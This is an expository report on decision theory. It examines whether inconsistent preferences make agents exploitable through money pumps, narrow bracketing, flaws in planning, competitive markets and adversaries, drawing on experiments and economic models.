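An agent's rate is what it would give for one more hour, and this usually depends on how many hours it has. Trade can therefore bring the rates at work and at home closer without changing anyone's tastes. With separate accounts, each trade leaves fewer hours at work and more at home. Suppose each trade raises the work rate by 0.25 and lowers the home rate by the same amount. If the rates start at 3 and 5, they meet at 4 after four trades. If each trade costs the trader 1 credit, trading stops after two, with the rates at 3.50 and 4.50, because the gap no longer exceeds the cost.

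With shared holdings this doesn't happen, because the agent gets its hour back. If it takes the hour to work the next morning, the trader can repeat the trades. The agent loses credits each round but ends with the same number of hours, so no change in its hours affects its rates.

As an agent gets poorer, both of its rates may fall without coming into agreement. Suppose the agent starts with 100 credits and always values an hour at 3% of its balance when at work and at 5% when at home. The trader can take up to 2% of the remaining balance in each round. If trading costs nothing, the trader can keep going indefinitely. If a round costs 1 credit, the trader stops when the agent has 50 credits left, because the gap between the two rates is then 1 credit, which only covers the cost. The agent has lost half its money, and its rate at home is still five-thirds of its rate at work.

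Standard money pumps avoid this complication by assumption. Rabinowicz requires payments too small to change the agent's preferences. Gustafsson shows that an agent can end up more than $1 million poorer if adding the same amount of money to every option, or subtracting it, would never change the agent's preferences. Repeated trade alone can therefore close the gap between the agent's rates if the hours stay where the trader delivers them. If the hours keep returning to the start, the agent has to change its rates or its way of deciding. Competition between traders might reduce the agent's loss to little more than the traders' costs, but its rates would still be 3 and 5.

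### Adding the trades together

Schick's more basic objection to money pumps and Dutch books is that they add up values without justification. Each of the trader's offers is worth 0.10 to the agent on its own, but it doesn't follow that the two together are worth 0.20. If the agent considers both at once, it can see that it would pay 1.80 for nothing, and can refuse the pair without changing either rate. Schick therefore rejects the package principle introduced earlier. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about agents who care about the net outcome of all their transactions. Such an agent might turn down a bet she would otherwise take because she already has a large bet that she will buy no more bets today.

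Skyrms suggested that anyone vulnerable to a Dutch book must be logically confused, because they like an arrangement when it comes in pieces but dislike it when they see it whole. Rabinowicz replies that they need not be confused, because the value of a whole often differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives.

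Hours of computing can work this way too. Suppose that in every context an agent values its first hour at 5 and a second hour at 3. If it has two hours, it will sell one for 3.10. But the trader can't then sell the hour back for 4.90, because the agent still has one hour and would pay at most 3 for another. So the trader can't exploit the agent this way, even though the agent doesn't value two hours at twice the value of one. The original agent differs because, with the same holdings, it values an additional hour at 3 or 5 depending on the context.

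In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) says an agent has divided-mind inconsistency if it gives two different values to the same thing at the same time and those values guide its choices. He considers this a flaw even before anyone trades. An exploiter can sell the thing to the agent at the higher value and buy it back at the lower one, but the sure loss only illustrates the inconsistency. So it doesn't matter that real exploiters may be rare or that the agent could refuse to deal.

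Armendt still has to answer Schick's objection when the "same thing" is a package of bets. A bet that a die will land on five or six pays the same as a bet on five and a bet on six together, so a consistent agent must value the single bet and the pair equally. But consistency alone doesn't require the pair's value to equal the sum of the two bets' separate values. Armendt replies that people who refuse the pair usually do so because losing both bets would be more than twice as bad as losing one. In that case they should also refuse a single bet at double the stake, so their objection is to the earlier assumption that an agent's odds stay the same whatever the stakes.

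This reply covers the most common reason for refusing a package, but Armendt doesn't present it as a proof, and he doesn't think utility theory is certain to supply one. Expected utilities add up, but a critic can say that theorists chose their axioms partly to get that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia still treats the assumption that values add up as a difficulty for his account.

The agent with two rates doesn't raise this difficulty, because it puts two values on the same hour. It is less clear that it holds both values at the same time. It could be described as always having both rates, as standing dispositions, or as changing its mind on the way home, which Armendt treats as a separate kind of inconsistency. His defence also creates a problem for anyone who wants to predict that agents will become consistent. If the flaw lies in the valuations and the loss merely illustrates it, an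 agent that never meets a trader is just as inconsistent but risks no loss. Armendt himself allows that the flaw may be minor, or outweighed by the rewards of keeping it.

Rabinowicz argues that a logically competent agent who prefers being better off is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately. The requirements of consistency are therefore practical safeguards for agents that decide this way. If the agent is going to decide about hours at work and at home separately, it should use the same rate in both. If it can choose among whole combinations of deals, it can keep both rates and pick the bottom right cell of the table. Choosing among combinations is fairly easy when all the offers arrive together, but harder when they arrive hours apart, because the agent has to work out the combinations in advance and then stick to its plan in the evening, when buying looks attractive.

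In the formal argument, the package principle combines two separate choices into one result, as the movable hour and the common balance do in the example. Schick is right that an agent needn't value the two trades together at the sum of their separate values. But if the agent never considers them together, it will accept each on its own merits, and its balance will fall by 1.80 however it would have valued the pair.

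## Losses that need no exploiter

An agent can lose money through separate decisions even when nobody is trying to exploit it. This can happen whenever the decisions affect the same thing, such as a bank balance or a finished project.

### Two gambles, one payment

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two choices to make at the same time. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with small sums of real money. The first decision was between:

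- A: a sure gain of £2.40
- B: a 25% chance of gaining £10, and otherwise nothing

The second was between:

- C: a sure loss of £7.50
- D: a 75% chance of losing £10, and otherwise nothing

Participants were asked to look at both decisions before choosing, and were told that the gains and losses from both would count toward their payment.

Each decision on its own is a matter of taste. Many people would rather have a sure gain than a gamble, and would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory describes this pattern, and people who follow it choose A and D. The combined results look like this:

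| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C together have the same odds as A and D but leave the person 10p better off in each case. Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer B and C, whatever they think of risk, so the combination of A and D is dominated.

This loss is weaker than a Dutch book, because someone who chose A and D has accepted worse odds than they could have had but won't do worse every time. A separate random draw settles each gamble, so they might win on D, and finish £2.40 up, on an occasion when B would have paid nothing.

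Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means making each decision separately even though the results add up. Someone who brackets broadly considers all the combinations and picks the best. A person who chooses A and D need not have two sets of preferences, unlike the agent that priced an hour of computing differently at work and at home. They may apply one rule throughout, being cautious about gains and bold about losses. Their mistake is applying it to the result of each decision instead of to the total, which is what they receive.

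### The price of a risk

D is the same gamble as B with £10 taken off each result. Suppose someone considers B as good as a sure £2.30, and D as good as a sure loss of £7.30. B pays £2.50 on average, so this person would give up 20p to avoid the risk. D loses £7.50 on average, so they would give up 20p to keep the risk. The amount a person would give up to avoid a risk is called the risk premium. It is 20p for B and minus 20p for D.

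This person now faces two choices. In the first, they can have B or a sure £2.31, and they take the sure money. In the second, they can have D or a sure loss of £7.31, and they take the gamble. Together, their choices give them a 25% chance of gaining £2.31 and a 75% chance of losing £7.69. The opposite choices would have given them a 25% chance of gaining £2.69 and a 75% chance of losing £7.31, which is 38p better in both cases. The 38p is the 40p difference between the two risk premiums, minus the two pennies that tipped the choices.

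Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the same construction works for any gamble. If a person's risk premium changes by more than a given amount when every result of a gamble goes up or down by the same sum, there is a pair of choices in which bracketing narrowly costs them that amount. Even someone who is always cautious can lose money this way. If they would give up 20p to avoid a risk at one level and 5p at another, they can lose almost 15p, because they pay to remove the risk where that is expensive and keep it where removing it is cheap. Doing the reverse would leave them with the same risk and more money.

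An agent that looks at each gamble separately is sure to avoid dominated combinations only if its risk premium for a gamble stays the same at every level of payoff. Among expected-utility maximizers, this means constant absolute risk aversion, with a linear or exponential utility function. The theorem therefore applies to many agents that satisfy all four axioms in every choice. For example, an agent might become less cautious about a £10 gamble as the sums attached to it get larger. This breaks no axiom, but if the agent judges its gambles separately, it will choose a dominated combination in some pair of choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that broad bracketing must be complete to prevent this. An agent that gives nearly all its weight to the total, and only a little to each separate result, will still choose a dominated pair somewhere unless its risk attitude is constant.

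Even a constant attitude protects an agent only if the gambles are independent. Suppose someone holds two tickets on the same coin toss, one paying £10 for heads and the other £10 for tails. Together they are worth £10. If she dislikes risk, she may value each ticket at £4.50. If she also considers them separately, she will sell each one for £4.60 and end up with £9.20 instead of £10, however the coin lands. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect this to Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem. When gambles can depend on the same events, a narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of choices. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, describe a related mistake, in which investors who ignore the risks they already carry would pass up investments that offset them, because each one looks risky on its own.

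### How often people choose the worse pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the original pair in a laboratory in London and in a representative survey in the United States, where they added further pairs. They gave some people the two decisions and others a single choice among the four combinations, with the payoffs added up for them. The table shows the share who chose the dominated combination.

| Choices and stakes | Two decisions | Combinations shown |
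|---|---|---|
| Original pair, small real sums | 28% | 0% |
| Original pair, large imaginary sums (survey) | 66% | 6% |
| Pair costing $75 on average, imaginary (survey) | 40% | 3% |
| Pair with one gamble that could win or lose, imaginary (survey) | 50% | 29% |

In the laboratory, 54% chose the worse pair when the sums were large and imaginary, and the overall rate for the original pair at such stakes was about 60%. Tversky and Kahneman had found higher rates of 60% with small real stakes and 73% with large imaginary ones.

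In the first three rows, dominated choices almost disappear when people are shown the totals. The payoffs and odds are the same in both columns, so presenting the decisions separately must cause most of these choices. In the fourth row, however, 29% still turned down the better combination when shown the totals, although it pays $100 more half the time and the same otherwise. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this. The cause probably also accounts for some of the 50% who chose badly when the decisions were separate.

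On the other hand, counting dominated choices misses narrow bracketers whose tastes happen to lead them to a pair that isn't dominated. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from a statistical model that people made 89% of the survey decisions narrowly, though the model assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mathematical skill made little difference. People who solved three maths problems correctly had a 9% lower rate of dominated choices, which could be chance.

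These experiments were designed to catch the mistake. From the preferences they estimated, Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that a typical respondent could forgo about $183 in a single well-chosen pair of decisions, with sums between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. If no exploiter is choosing the pairs, an agent's losses depend on how often costly pairs turn up, which Rabin and Weizsäcker don't try to measure. But they point out that when an agent faces many varied decisions, getting just one pair wrong is enough for its choices as a whole to be dominated.

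### Shopping in two places

Risk isn't essential. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, had people spend tokens on imaginary apples and oranges, which the experimenters then converted into money. With *a* apples and *o* oranges, a participant earned

(2/5) × (√*a* + √*o*)² dollars,

so a mixture paid better than a pile of one fruit. In one round, participants had 30 tokens to spend where apples and oranges each cost 3, and another 24 tokens to spend where an apple cost 3 and an orange cost 2. Only the total amount of fruit counted.

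Someone who treats the two places separately does best by buying 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first, then 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second. This gives 9 apples and 11 oranges, worth $15.96. Someone who considers both places together buys only apples in the first and only oranges in the second, and gets 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56. This combined basket has more of both fruits, so it would be better under any formula in which more of each fruit increases the total value.

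The separate shopper acts on two exchange rates. An apple costs one orange at the first place and one and a half at the second. By buying some of each fruit at both places, the shopper gives up one and a half oranges for an apple they could have had for one. Their preferences are the same at both places, but the price lists differ, and the shopper keeps acting on two rates because they never compare the lists.

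Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments, each with about a hundred people. One was the fruit experiment, and in the other two, participants chose investments or divided money between two strangers. Ellis and Freeman compared each person's choices with the predictions of narrow and broad bracketing, allowing for some models fitting more patterns of behaviour than others. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants and broad bracketing 13%, while 6% fell in between. Broad bracketing was most common in the fruit experiment, at 27%. In that experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less from the two-part rounds than broad bracketers did.

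In an online version of the investment experiment, some of the 200 participants were told to examine both parts first. The instruction led more of them to look at both parts but hardly changed their choices, and only two people in the whole experiment qualified as broad bracketers. In the version with the two parts on separate tabs, 28 people opened both tabs before choosing in both two-part rounds, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly. Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants, by contrast, mostly chose well once they could see the totals. People seem to find it hard to combine the decisions, even when they have seen both.

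A computer program could easily work out the four combinations in the original experiment. But ten two-option decisions have 1,024 combinations, and each additional one doubles the number. Any agent that makes many decisions will have to make some of them separately, so it matters when that is safe.

### When separate decisions are safe

Deciding separately does no harm if preferences are additive, meaning that the value of a total is always the sum of the values of its parts:

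V(*x* + *y*) = V(*x*) + V(*y*).

An agent with such preferences gets the best total by picking the best option in each decision, because what it gets from one decision doesn't change what it wants from another. Suppose a shopper values an apple at 1.2 oranges however much fruit she has. She buys only apples where an apple costs one orange, and only oranges where it costs one and a half. She comes home with 10 apples and 12 oranges, the same as the shopper who compared the price lists, without having to compare them herself.

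Ellis and Freeman prove that when the results of decisions add up, as they do here, linear preferences like hers are the only ones that always lead to the same choices whether the agent decides separately or jointly. Linear preferences have a fixed exchange rate between any two goods, in every context and at every quantity. In the previous section, Rabinowicz advised an agent that decides separately to use the same rate everywhere. That advice guarantees safety only if the rate also doesn't depend on how much the agent already has, and few people value a tenth apple as much as a first.

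An agent can still decide separately in each context without waste when the contexts offer the same terms, even if its preferences are far from additive. If both places had charged the same prices, the narrow shopper could not have got more of one fruit without getting less of the other.

People often fail to compare differing terms, even when comparing them is easy. Suppose an experiment offers either money now or more money later, at a higher interest rate than a bank charges on loans. Participants who considered the offer and the loan together would take the later payment and borrow from the bank if they needed cash sooner. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* tested whether people do this, using instant bank transfers to make it simple and obvious. The evidence suggested that they don't. People seemed to treat the experiment's money separately from their other money, although it all arrived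 in the same bank account.

### Stored values and a distant goal

A plan can also connect contexts, because an agent's early actions affect what it can achieve later. In one possible game, an agent holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn it can keep the number, add 2 or subtract 1, without leaving the range. Its score is the number it holds at the end.

A program can solve this by working backwards from the end. It calculates the best final score it could reach from each number at each stage and stores these values in a table, called a cache. With one turn left, for example, 97 is worth 99 points, because the program can add 2. Once the table is complete, the program only has to compare the stored values of the numbers available on each turn and move to the highest-valued one.

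Suppose one entry is wrong. With one turn left, 94 is worth 96 points, but the table gives it 120. A program that holds 95 with two turns left ought to add 2 twice and finish on 99. Instead it subtracts 1 to reach 94, adds 2 on its last turn, and finishes on 96. It has lost 3 points by its own standard without anyone else being involved.

People's values can contain similar errors. Someone who hears often enough that a slogan is worth spreading may keep spreading it long after it stops helping them get anything else they want.

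We can find the error without checking the whole table, because each entry should equal the best of the entries that the program could move to next. If V*ₜ*(*s*) is the stored value of being in state *s* at time *t*, the rule is

V*ₜ*(*s*) = max V*ₜ*₊₁(*s*′),

where the maximum is over every state *s*′ that the agent can reach in one move. At the end of the game, the stored value is simply the utility of the final state. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If every entry obeys the rule, then always moving to the highest stored value leads to the best possible final result.

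The agent's goal appears only in the last column of the table. The rule for the earlier columns depends on which moves are possible, so it is the same whether the agent wants a high, low or even final number. An observer can therefore sometimes show that an agent's choices serve no final goal at all. Suppose the three contracts offered to the professor with cyclic preferences are only steps toward something later. If the professor always picks A over B, B over C and C over A at the same stage, the stored values would have to satisfy V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A), which is impossible. A goal concerned only with the final outcome could explain those choices only if the professor was indifferent among the contracts and picked arbitrarily.

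This gives the argument for consistency a form that doesn't need a trader. An agent whose values at different stages don't fit together will miss its own goal. But the argument works only for agents whose goals lie in the future. If rewards can also arrive along the way, the rule becomes

V*ₜ*(*s*) = *rₜ*(*s*) + max V*ₜ*₊₁(*s*′),

where *rₜ*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* at time *t*. Whatever numbers the table contains, we can now choose rewards that make them correct, by setting each reward equal to the difference between an entry and the best entry that follows it. The entry of 120 is no mistake for an agent that gets a bonus of 24 points for holding 94 with one turn left, and suitable penalties for the three numbers that lead there. Such an agent is right to subtract 1 from 95.

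If the agent also gets rewards along the way, any behaviour, even a stone's, fits some set of rewards, just as any behaviour fits some preferences about whole histories. The Bellman equation therefore constrains an agent's behaviour only to the extent that the agent cares about outcomes that come well after its choices. The game also leaves out chance. A table with small errors probably leads to only slightly worse results, but the simple version of the argument doesn't prove this.

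### How an agent acts, and where

Most agents we know pursue future goals but also care about how they act in the meantime. Someone may want to be out of debt in five years and also to deal honestly with everyone until then. If we treat honesty as a reward along the way, an observer who sees her turn down a profitable lie can't tell whether she has miscalculated or is acting on principle. If we instead treat honesty as a limit on what she is willing to do, her plan should still be consistent within that limit. For example, making extra payments on a loan at 5% while a loan at 20% goes unpaid is a mistake that her honesty doesn't explain.

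People also care about how pleasant or unpleasant things are now, and they form their values while they are still learning how the world works. They can still incur losses where they do have a long-term goal, but these two facts make it harder to infer from someone's inconsistency at one moment that the person is failing at anything.

Another objection is that agents do most of their optimizing within boundaries. An animal regulates conditions inside its body but not the weather, and a company organizes its own factories but not its neighbours'. The Bellman equation still applies to them, since an animal regulates its body partly to survive and breed later. The boundaries do, however, reduce the number of values that have to be consistent with each other. A company with two factories has reason to value an hour on the same kind of machine equally in both, but it doesn't need to value time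 on a machine it can't use, buy or rent.

### Dividing a budget within a plan

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of hours before a program's release to fix as many faults as possible across its two modules. It works on the first module until an hour would fix fewer than 3 faults, and on the second until an hour would fix only 5. Its time runs out just as it reaches both limits. The last hour on the first module fixed 3 faults, and one more hour on the second would have fixed 5, so spending that hour on the second instead would have fixed 2 more faults in total.

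Each further hour moved brings a smaller gain. If every hour moved raises the return in the first module by 0.1 faults and lowers it in the second by 0.1, the two returns meet at 4 after ten hours. Moving those ten hours lets the agent fix about 10 more faults in the same total time. A trader could have exploited the same two rates by arbitrage, but here the agent incurs the loss without one.

Unequal returns are wasteful only if the agent can move hours between the modules. If the two modules need different machines and neither machine can do the other's work, returns of 3 and 5 are efficient. They can also be efficient if the agent has already moved every hour out of the first module and has none left to move. The shopper who bought only apples in one place and only oranges in the other was in a similar position.

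The returns must also be in units of the agent's final goal. If a fault in the first module does twice as much harm as one in the second, fixing 3 faults in the first is worth as much as fixing 6 in the second. An agent that wants to prevent harm should then move hours toward the first module. The agent can value faults differently, but a plan requires an hour to have the same value, in terms of the final goal, wherever the agent could use it.

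### Beyond the plan's own span

An agent's values in contexts its plan will never reach can disagree with its other values without making the plan worse. In the number game, an agent that starts on 10 can reach at most 30 in ten turns, so the table's wrong entry for 94 will never affect it. If there were a 1% chance of starting in a position from which the error would lose the agent 3 points, the expected loss would be 0.03 points, and checking the table would be worthwhile only if doing so lost the agent less than that.

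The number of contexts a plan affects depends more on what the plan uses than on how long it lasts. A plan to grow a hedge may take twenty years and involve only the hedge, while a plan to save for a house can involve almost everything a household buys, because money spent on anything else delays the purchase. The earlier mismatch between Tuesday's delivery and Saturday's trip, for example, would delay it by wasting £20. But if tea and coffee cost the same, the plan gives the household no reason to drink the same one at home and at work.

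Households often limit such a plan to a fixed sum, say £300 a month, and spend the rest as they like. Poor bargains then reduce what the rest can buy, but they don't delay the house. But the household can't take advantage of a month in which saving more, or less, would have been better. This arrangement makes sense if tracking every purchase would take more effort than it was worth.

An agent may also have two projects with nothing in common except the resources they use. Suppose it is restoring an archive and improving a garden, and each project has its own hours and credits. As with the separate accounts for work and home, if an hour is worth more credits in one project than in the other, a direct swap helps both. The agent therefore has a reason to make an hour worth the same number of credits in each. Once it does, no such swap is left, even if one project gets most of the resources.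 The agent can avoid this kind of waste without deciding how much progress on the garden would make up for a setback to the archive.

That question is harder to avoid if the agent reallocates its resources every month and cares about the total progress on each project. Suppose that in January it could have planted two more flower beds by restoring one fewer box of papers, and in February it could have restored one more box by planting one fewer bed. With both changes, it would have restored the same number of boxes and planted one more bed.

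## Whether competition and adversaries punish inconsistency across contexts

The agent that valued an hour of computing at 3 credits at work and 5 at home lost 1.80 credits because a trader quoted it a different price in each place. Suppose instead that many traders compete in both places until an hour costs 4 credits in each. The agent sells its hour at work for 4 and buys one at home for 4. It ends the day with one hour and the same number of credits, although its two rates are as far apart as before. A trader who offered it 3.10 at work would be too late, because the agent would already have sold its hour to someone else.

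Competition can therefore protect an inconsistent agent, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when it does.

### One price for everybody

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they believe eating one will save their life. In an ordinary market they pay what everyone else pays, so the mistake costs them nothing. If they believe only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

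Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result of this kind. The consumers in their model may want different things in different periods, each of which counts as a separate context, and may believe anything about their own future behaviour. In a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and nobody can set prices alone, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

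Laibson's worked example has a consumer called Naif, who starts with 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. On any day, Naif gives full weight to that day and half weight to each later one. On the first day Naif tries to maximize

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts consumed on each day and ln is the natural logarithm. On the second day Naif tries to maximize ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃. So on the first day Naif wants equal amounts for the second and third days, and on the second day wants twice as much for that day as for the next. Naif doesn't see this change coming.

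| Naif's holdings for days 1, 2 and 3 | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A lone arbitrageur offers Naif just enough to accept each trade. Naif ends up with less on every day, and the arbitrageur keeps about a third of a unit. When arbitrageurs compete, units trade one for one between days, so Naif loses nothing by swapping half a unit from the second day to the third and swapping it back the next day.

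Foresight would also have protected Naif. Even a lone arbitrageur can't pump a consumer with the same tastes who knows on the first day what they will want on the second. The arbitrageur's most profitable offer leaves that consumer with 3, 2 and 1.

### What the theorem requires

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the conditions. Consumers must know present and future prices, and those prices must not change between periods. Their preferences must also be time-separable, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of a separate value for each period, as it is for Naif.

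Laibson and Yariv themselves constructed a case that shows why separability matters. On the first day, a consumer cares only about *c*₃. On the second day, the same consumer maximizes

ln(*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With these tastes, a consumer who is buying for both remaining days on the second day will buy less for the third day the richer they are. On the first day, the consumer can therefore get more of the only thing they want by throwing some wealth away, and for some prices and starting holdings they do. This consumer loses wealth in a competitive market by foreseeing their own behaviour correctly, whereas Naif was at risk because of a failure to foresee it.

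Trading costs create another exception. Suppose the agent pays a fee of 0.10 credits on each trade in computing hours. It receives 3.90 at work and pays 4.10 at home, so it loses 0.20 credits a day even without an exploiter. If it wants only one hour at home and foresees the evening purchase, it will keep its hour and avoid both fees, but if it doesn't foresee the purchase, it will pay them every day. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the same work, concluded that where trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour.

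A competitive market also doesn't guarantee a good result. Laibson gives a consumer the same tastes as Naif but a starting position of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Trading one unit for one unit, the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so there has been no Dutch book, but the consumer's preferences on all three days rank this result below the starting position. The result is the same whether or not the consumer foresees their own behaviour. They would have done better in every context by not trading, or by committing on the first day to a plan they couldn't later undo. Laibson notes that irrevocable contracts are also risky, since the person who signs one may have made a mistake.

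An observer who sees only purchases might never notice that such a consumer is inconsistent. Selden and Wei show that with logarithmic preferences like Naif's, some consistent consumer would buy exactly the same things at every set of prices. For Naif, that consumer always gives the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. A competitive market therefore does not take Naif's wealth.

### Buyers who misjudge the deal

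Under the theorem, no one pays more than others for the same thing, but many real losses arise because people don't know what they are paying for. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018) reviews models in which some customers overlook part of a price. They may misread the contract or mispredict their own behaviour, like someone who opens a bank account intending never to overdraw it and then overdraws it every month.

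Suppose an account costs a bank £60 a year to run, and every customer will pay £40 in overdraft fees that they don't expect. Banks competing for these customers cut the annual charge to £20, so everyone pays £60 in total, the same as they would have paid had they understood the fees. A monopoly bank would instead charge as much as customers think the account is worth, and then collect another £40.

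This protection weakens when some customers foresee the fees and avoid them. If half do, a bank collects an average of £20 in fees per customer, so the annual charge settles at £40. The unwary half then pay £80 in total, and the careful half pay £40. The protection also weakens if banks can't lower the annual charge far enough. If every customer paid £90 in unexpected fees, full competition would require banks to pay people £30 to open an account, and many would open accounts just to collect the money. If the charge can't go below zero, banks would keep that £30.

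Firms also have little reason to teach customers about their mistakes. Suppose half the customers are careful and avoiding the old bank's fees takes £5 worth of effort. A new bank advertises a flat £60 charge and warns everyone about those fees. A customer who heeds the warning does better by staying at the old bank, paying £40 and spending £5 worth of effort. The warning therefore makes the old bank's customers less profitable without winning any of them for the new bank. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

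Credit cards may be a real-world case. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a 1991 finding by the economist Lawrence Ausubel that card issuers had earned far higher returns than the rest of the banking industry, although the market was competitive by the usual measures. Ausubel suggested that many cardholders expect not to borrow and then borrow anyway. If so, they choose the card by one set of preferences and use it by another, and competition has not given them back the money they lose as a result. But Ausubel inferred the mistake from the profits and didn't observe cardholders changing their minds.

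In some models, people lose money in markets even though their preferences don't change. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery and buy if that person did well. Suppose a £1 ticket pays £1.10 half the time and nothing otherwise. It is worth 55p on average, yet half of those who use this rule will see a winner and pay £1. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can also lose money in a market that runs over time, by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value.

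Spiegler's model of quack healers, which Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe, shows why adding competitors may not help. The healers' treatments have no effect. Each patient hears one story about each healer and one about someone who went untreated, and believes that each option will always turn out as it did in its story. Suppose there are two healers and half of all people recover whatever they do. One patient in eight will hear that the first healer's patient recovered while the other two people did not. The first healer can charge these patients as a monopolist would, because they believe that nobody else can cure them.

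Rubinstein and Spiegler use "money pump" more broadly than this report does. Their buyers lose because they draw a bad inference about the lottery. A buyer could make the same inference in every context, always prefer more money to less, and still lose. This result doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's, because Laibson and Yariv's consumers misjudge only themselves, not the goods.

### Whether losing traders disappear

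Laibson distinguishes two ways economists have used Dutch books to dismiss inconsistent preferences. Some argue that consumers with such preferences will go bankrupt and cease to matter. Others argue that such preferences must be rare, since we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines both, because these trades don't happen in a competitive market even if inconsistent preferences are common.

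The idea that markets eliminate poor decision-makers is older than the theorem. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive competition, whatever the reasons for their success. If all the managers in an industry guessed, and most of those who guessed badly went out of business, the industry might still look as though its managers had calculated how to maximize profit.

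Later economists tried to prove which traders survive. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, those whose predictions are most accurate end up with the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied the same question over many years and found that patience matters as well. In a simple version of their 2006 model, where the same random event repeats, each trader has a survival index,

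ln δ − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where δ is the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to the present one. The sum runs over the possible results, *p* is the true chance of each, and *q* is the chance the trader gives it. The trader with the highest index ends up with almost everything.

Suppose traders are betting on a fair coin toss. One trader correctly puts the chance of heads at 0.5 and has a δ of 0.95, which gives an index of about −0.051. Another wrongly puts it at 0.6 but has a δ of 0.98, which gives an index of about −0.041. The mistaken trader takes over the market by saving more. Blume and Easley also showed that when traders can't bet on some events, a trader with worse beliefs can drive out one with better beliefs even if both are equally patient.

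These results give little support to the claim that markets remove inconsistent agents. Everyone in Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's 2006 model maximizes expected utility, so even the losers are consistent. They lose because they save too little or predict badly. Naif would probably lose wealth relative to a more patient trader, but so would the consistent consumer who always uses weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓, at exactly the same rate. Alchian's argument covers inconsistent firms, but only if their inconsistency reduces their profits, which it may not do in a competitive market.

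### The price of complete immunity

Unlike a market, an adversary can tailor its offers to one victim. Because an exploiter could be looking for any flaw, an agent might seem to have reason to remove them all.

Bales doubts that becoming consistent would be worth the trouble. An agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. Like the trader in computing hours, a real exploiter needs to know about the flaw, have a reason to use it and have access to the goods. Consistency also does not protect against fraud or threats, so anyone determined to take the agent's money can use those instead.

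Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Developers who spend effort making a system's preferences consistent can't spend it on, say, improving the system's understanding of financial markets, which might prevent larger losses. No machine could calculate expected utilities over a detailed description of the world. A cruder description makes the calculation possible, but the agent has to ignore distinctions that may matter to it.

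Bales points to a further drawback when an agent with inconsistent preferences designs its own replacement. Suppose the professor with the three contracts could appoint a deputy with consistent preferences, who ranks A above B and B above C, and so A above C. If the deputy were given C, it would pay to exchange it for A. But the professor prefers C to A, and would think the deputy had paid for a worse contract. By making the deputy immune to money pumps, the professor gives up one of the three preferences in the cycle. Any agent that cares about what happens, regardless of who brings it about, therefore has a reason not to make such a replacement.

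Bales cites company boards and democracies as evidence that exploitable agents can do well. Many boards operate under harsh commercial pressure and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one among Alice, Bob and Carol. Democracies compete with other states while their governments' preferences change from one election to the next. Either their losses from exploitation are small or something else makes up for them. This evidence is suggestive at best. We don't know how often real boards have cyclic majorities, and boards may survive because their procedures protect them. For example, a board may refuse to reopen a matter it has voted on, which would stop a trader from leading it round the cycle.

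Bales also questions whether greater intelligence brings greater consistency. Some researchers have found that many animals conform to the axioms of expected-utility theory better than people do. This may be because an agent that notices more about the world has preferences about more things, and so has more chances to contradict itself.

Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, which is that the risk of exploitation pushes capable agents toward consistency, mainly in situations they are likely to meet and most strongly where exploitation is a serious danger. An agent shaped only by this pressure might price goods carefully in markets full of clever traders but still have inconsistent preferences elsewhere.

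### Exploiters who go looking

Bales's case depends partly on exploiters being scarce, and that could change. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay on selection among agents, describes a hypothetical population of replicators with randomly assigned reflexes. Some waste effort by changing one situation into another and then back again. In a world without other agents, this happens only when they chance upon the situations that trigger those reflexes. The danger increases once some replicators have consistent reflexes, because they can seek out the inconsistent ones and exploit them for resources.

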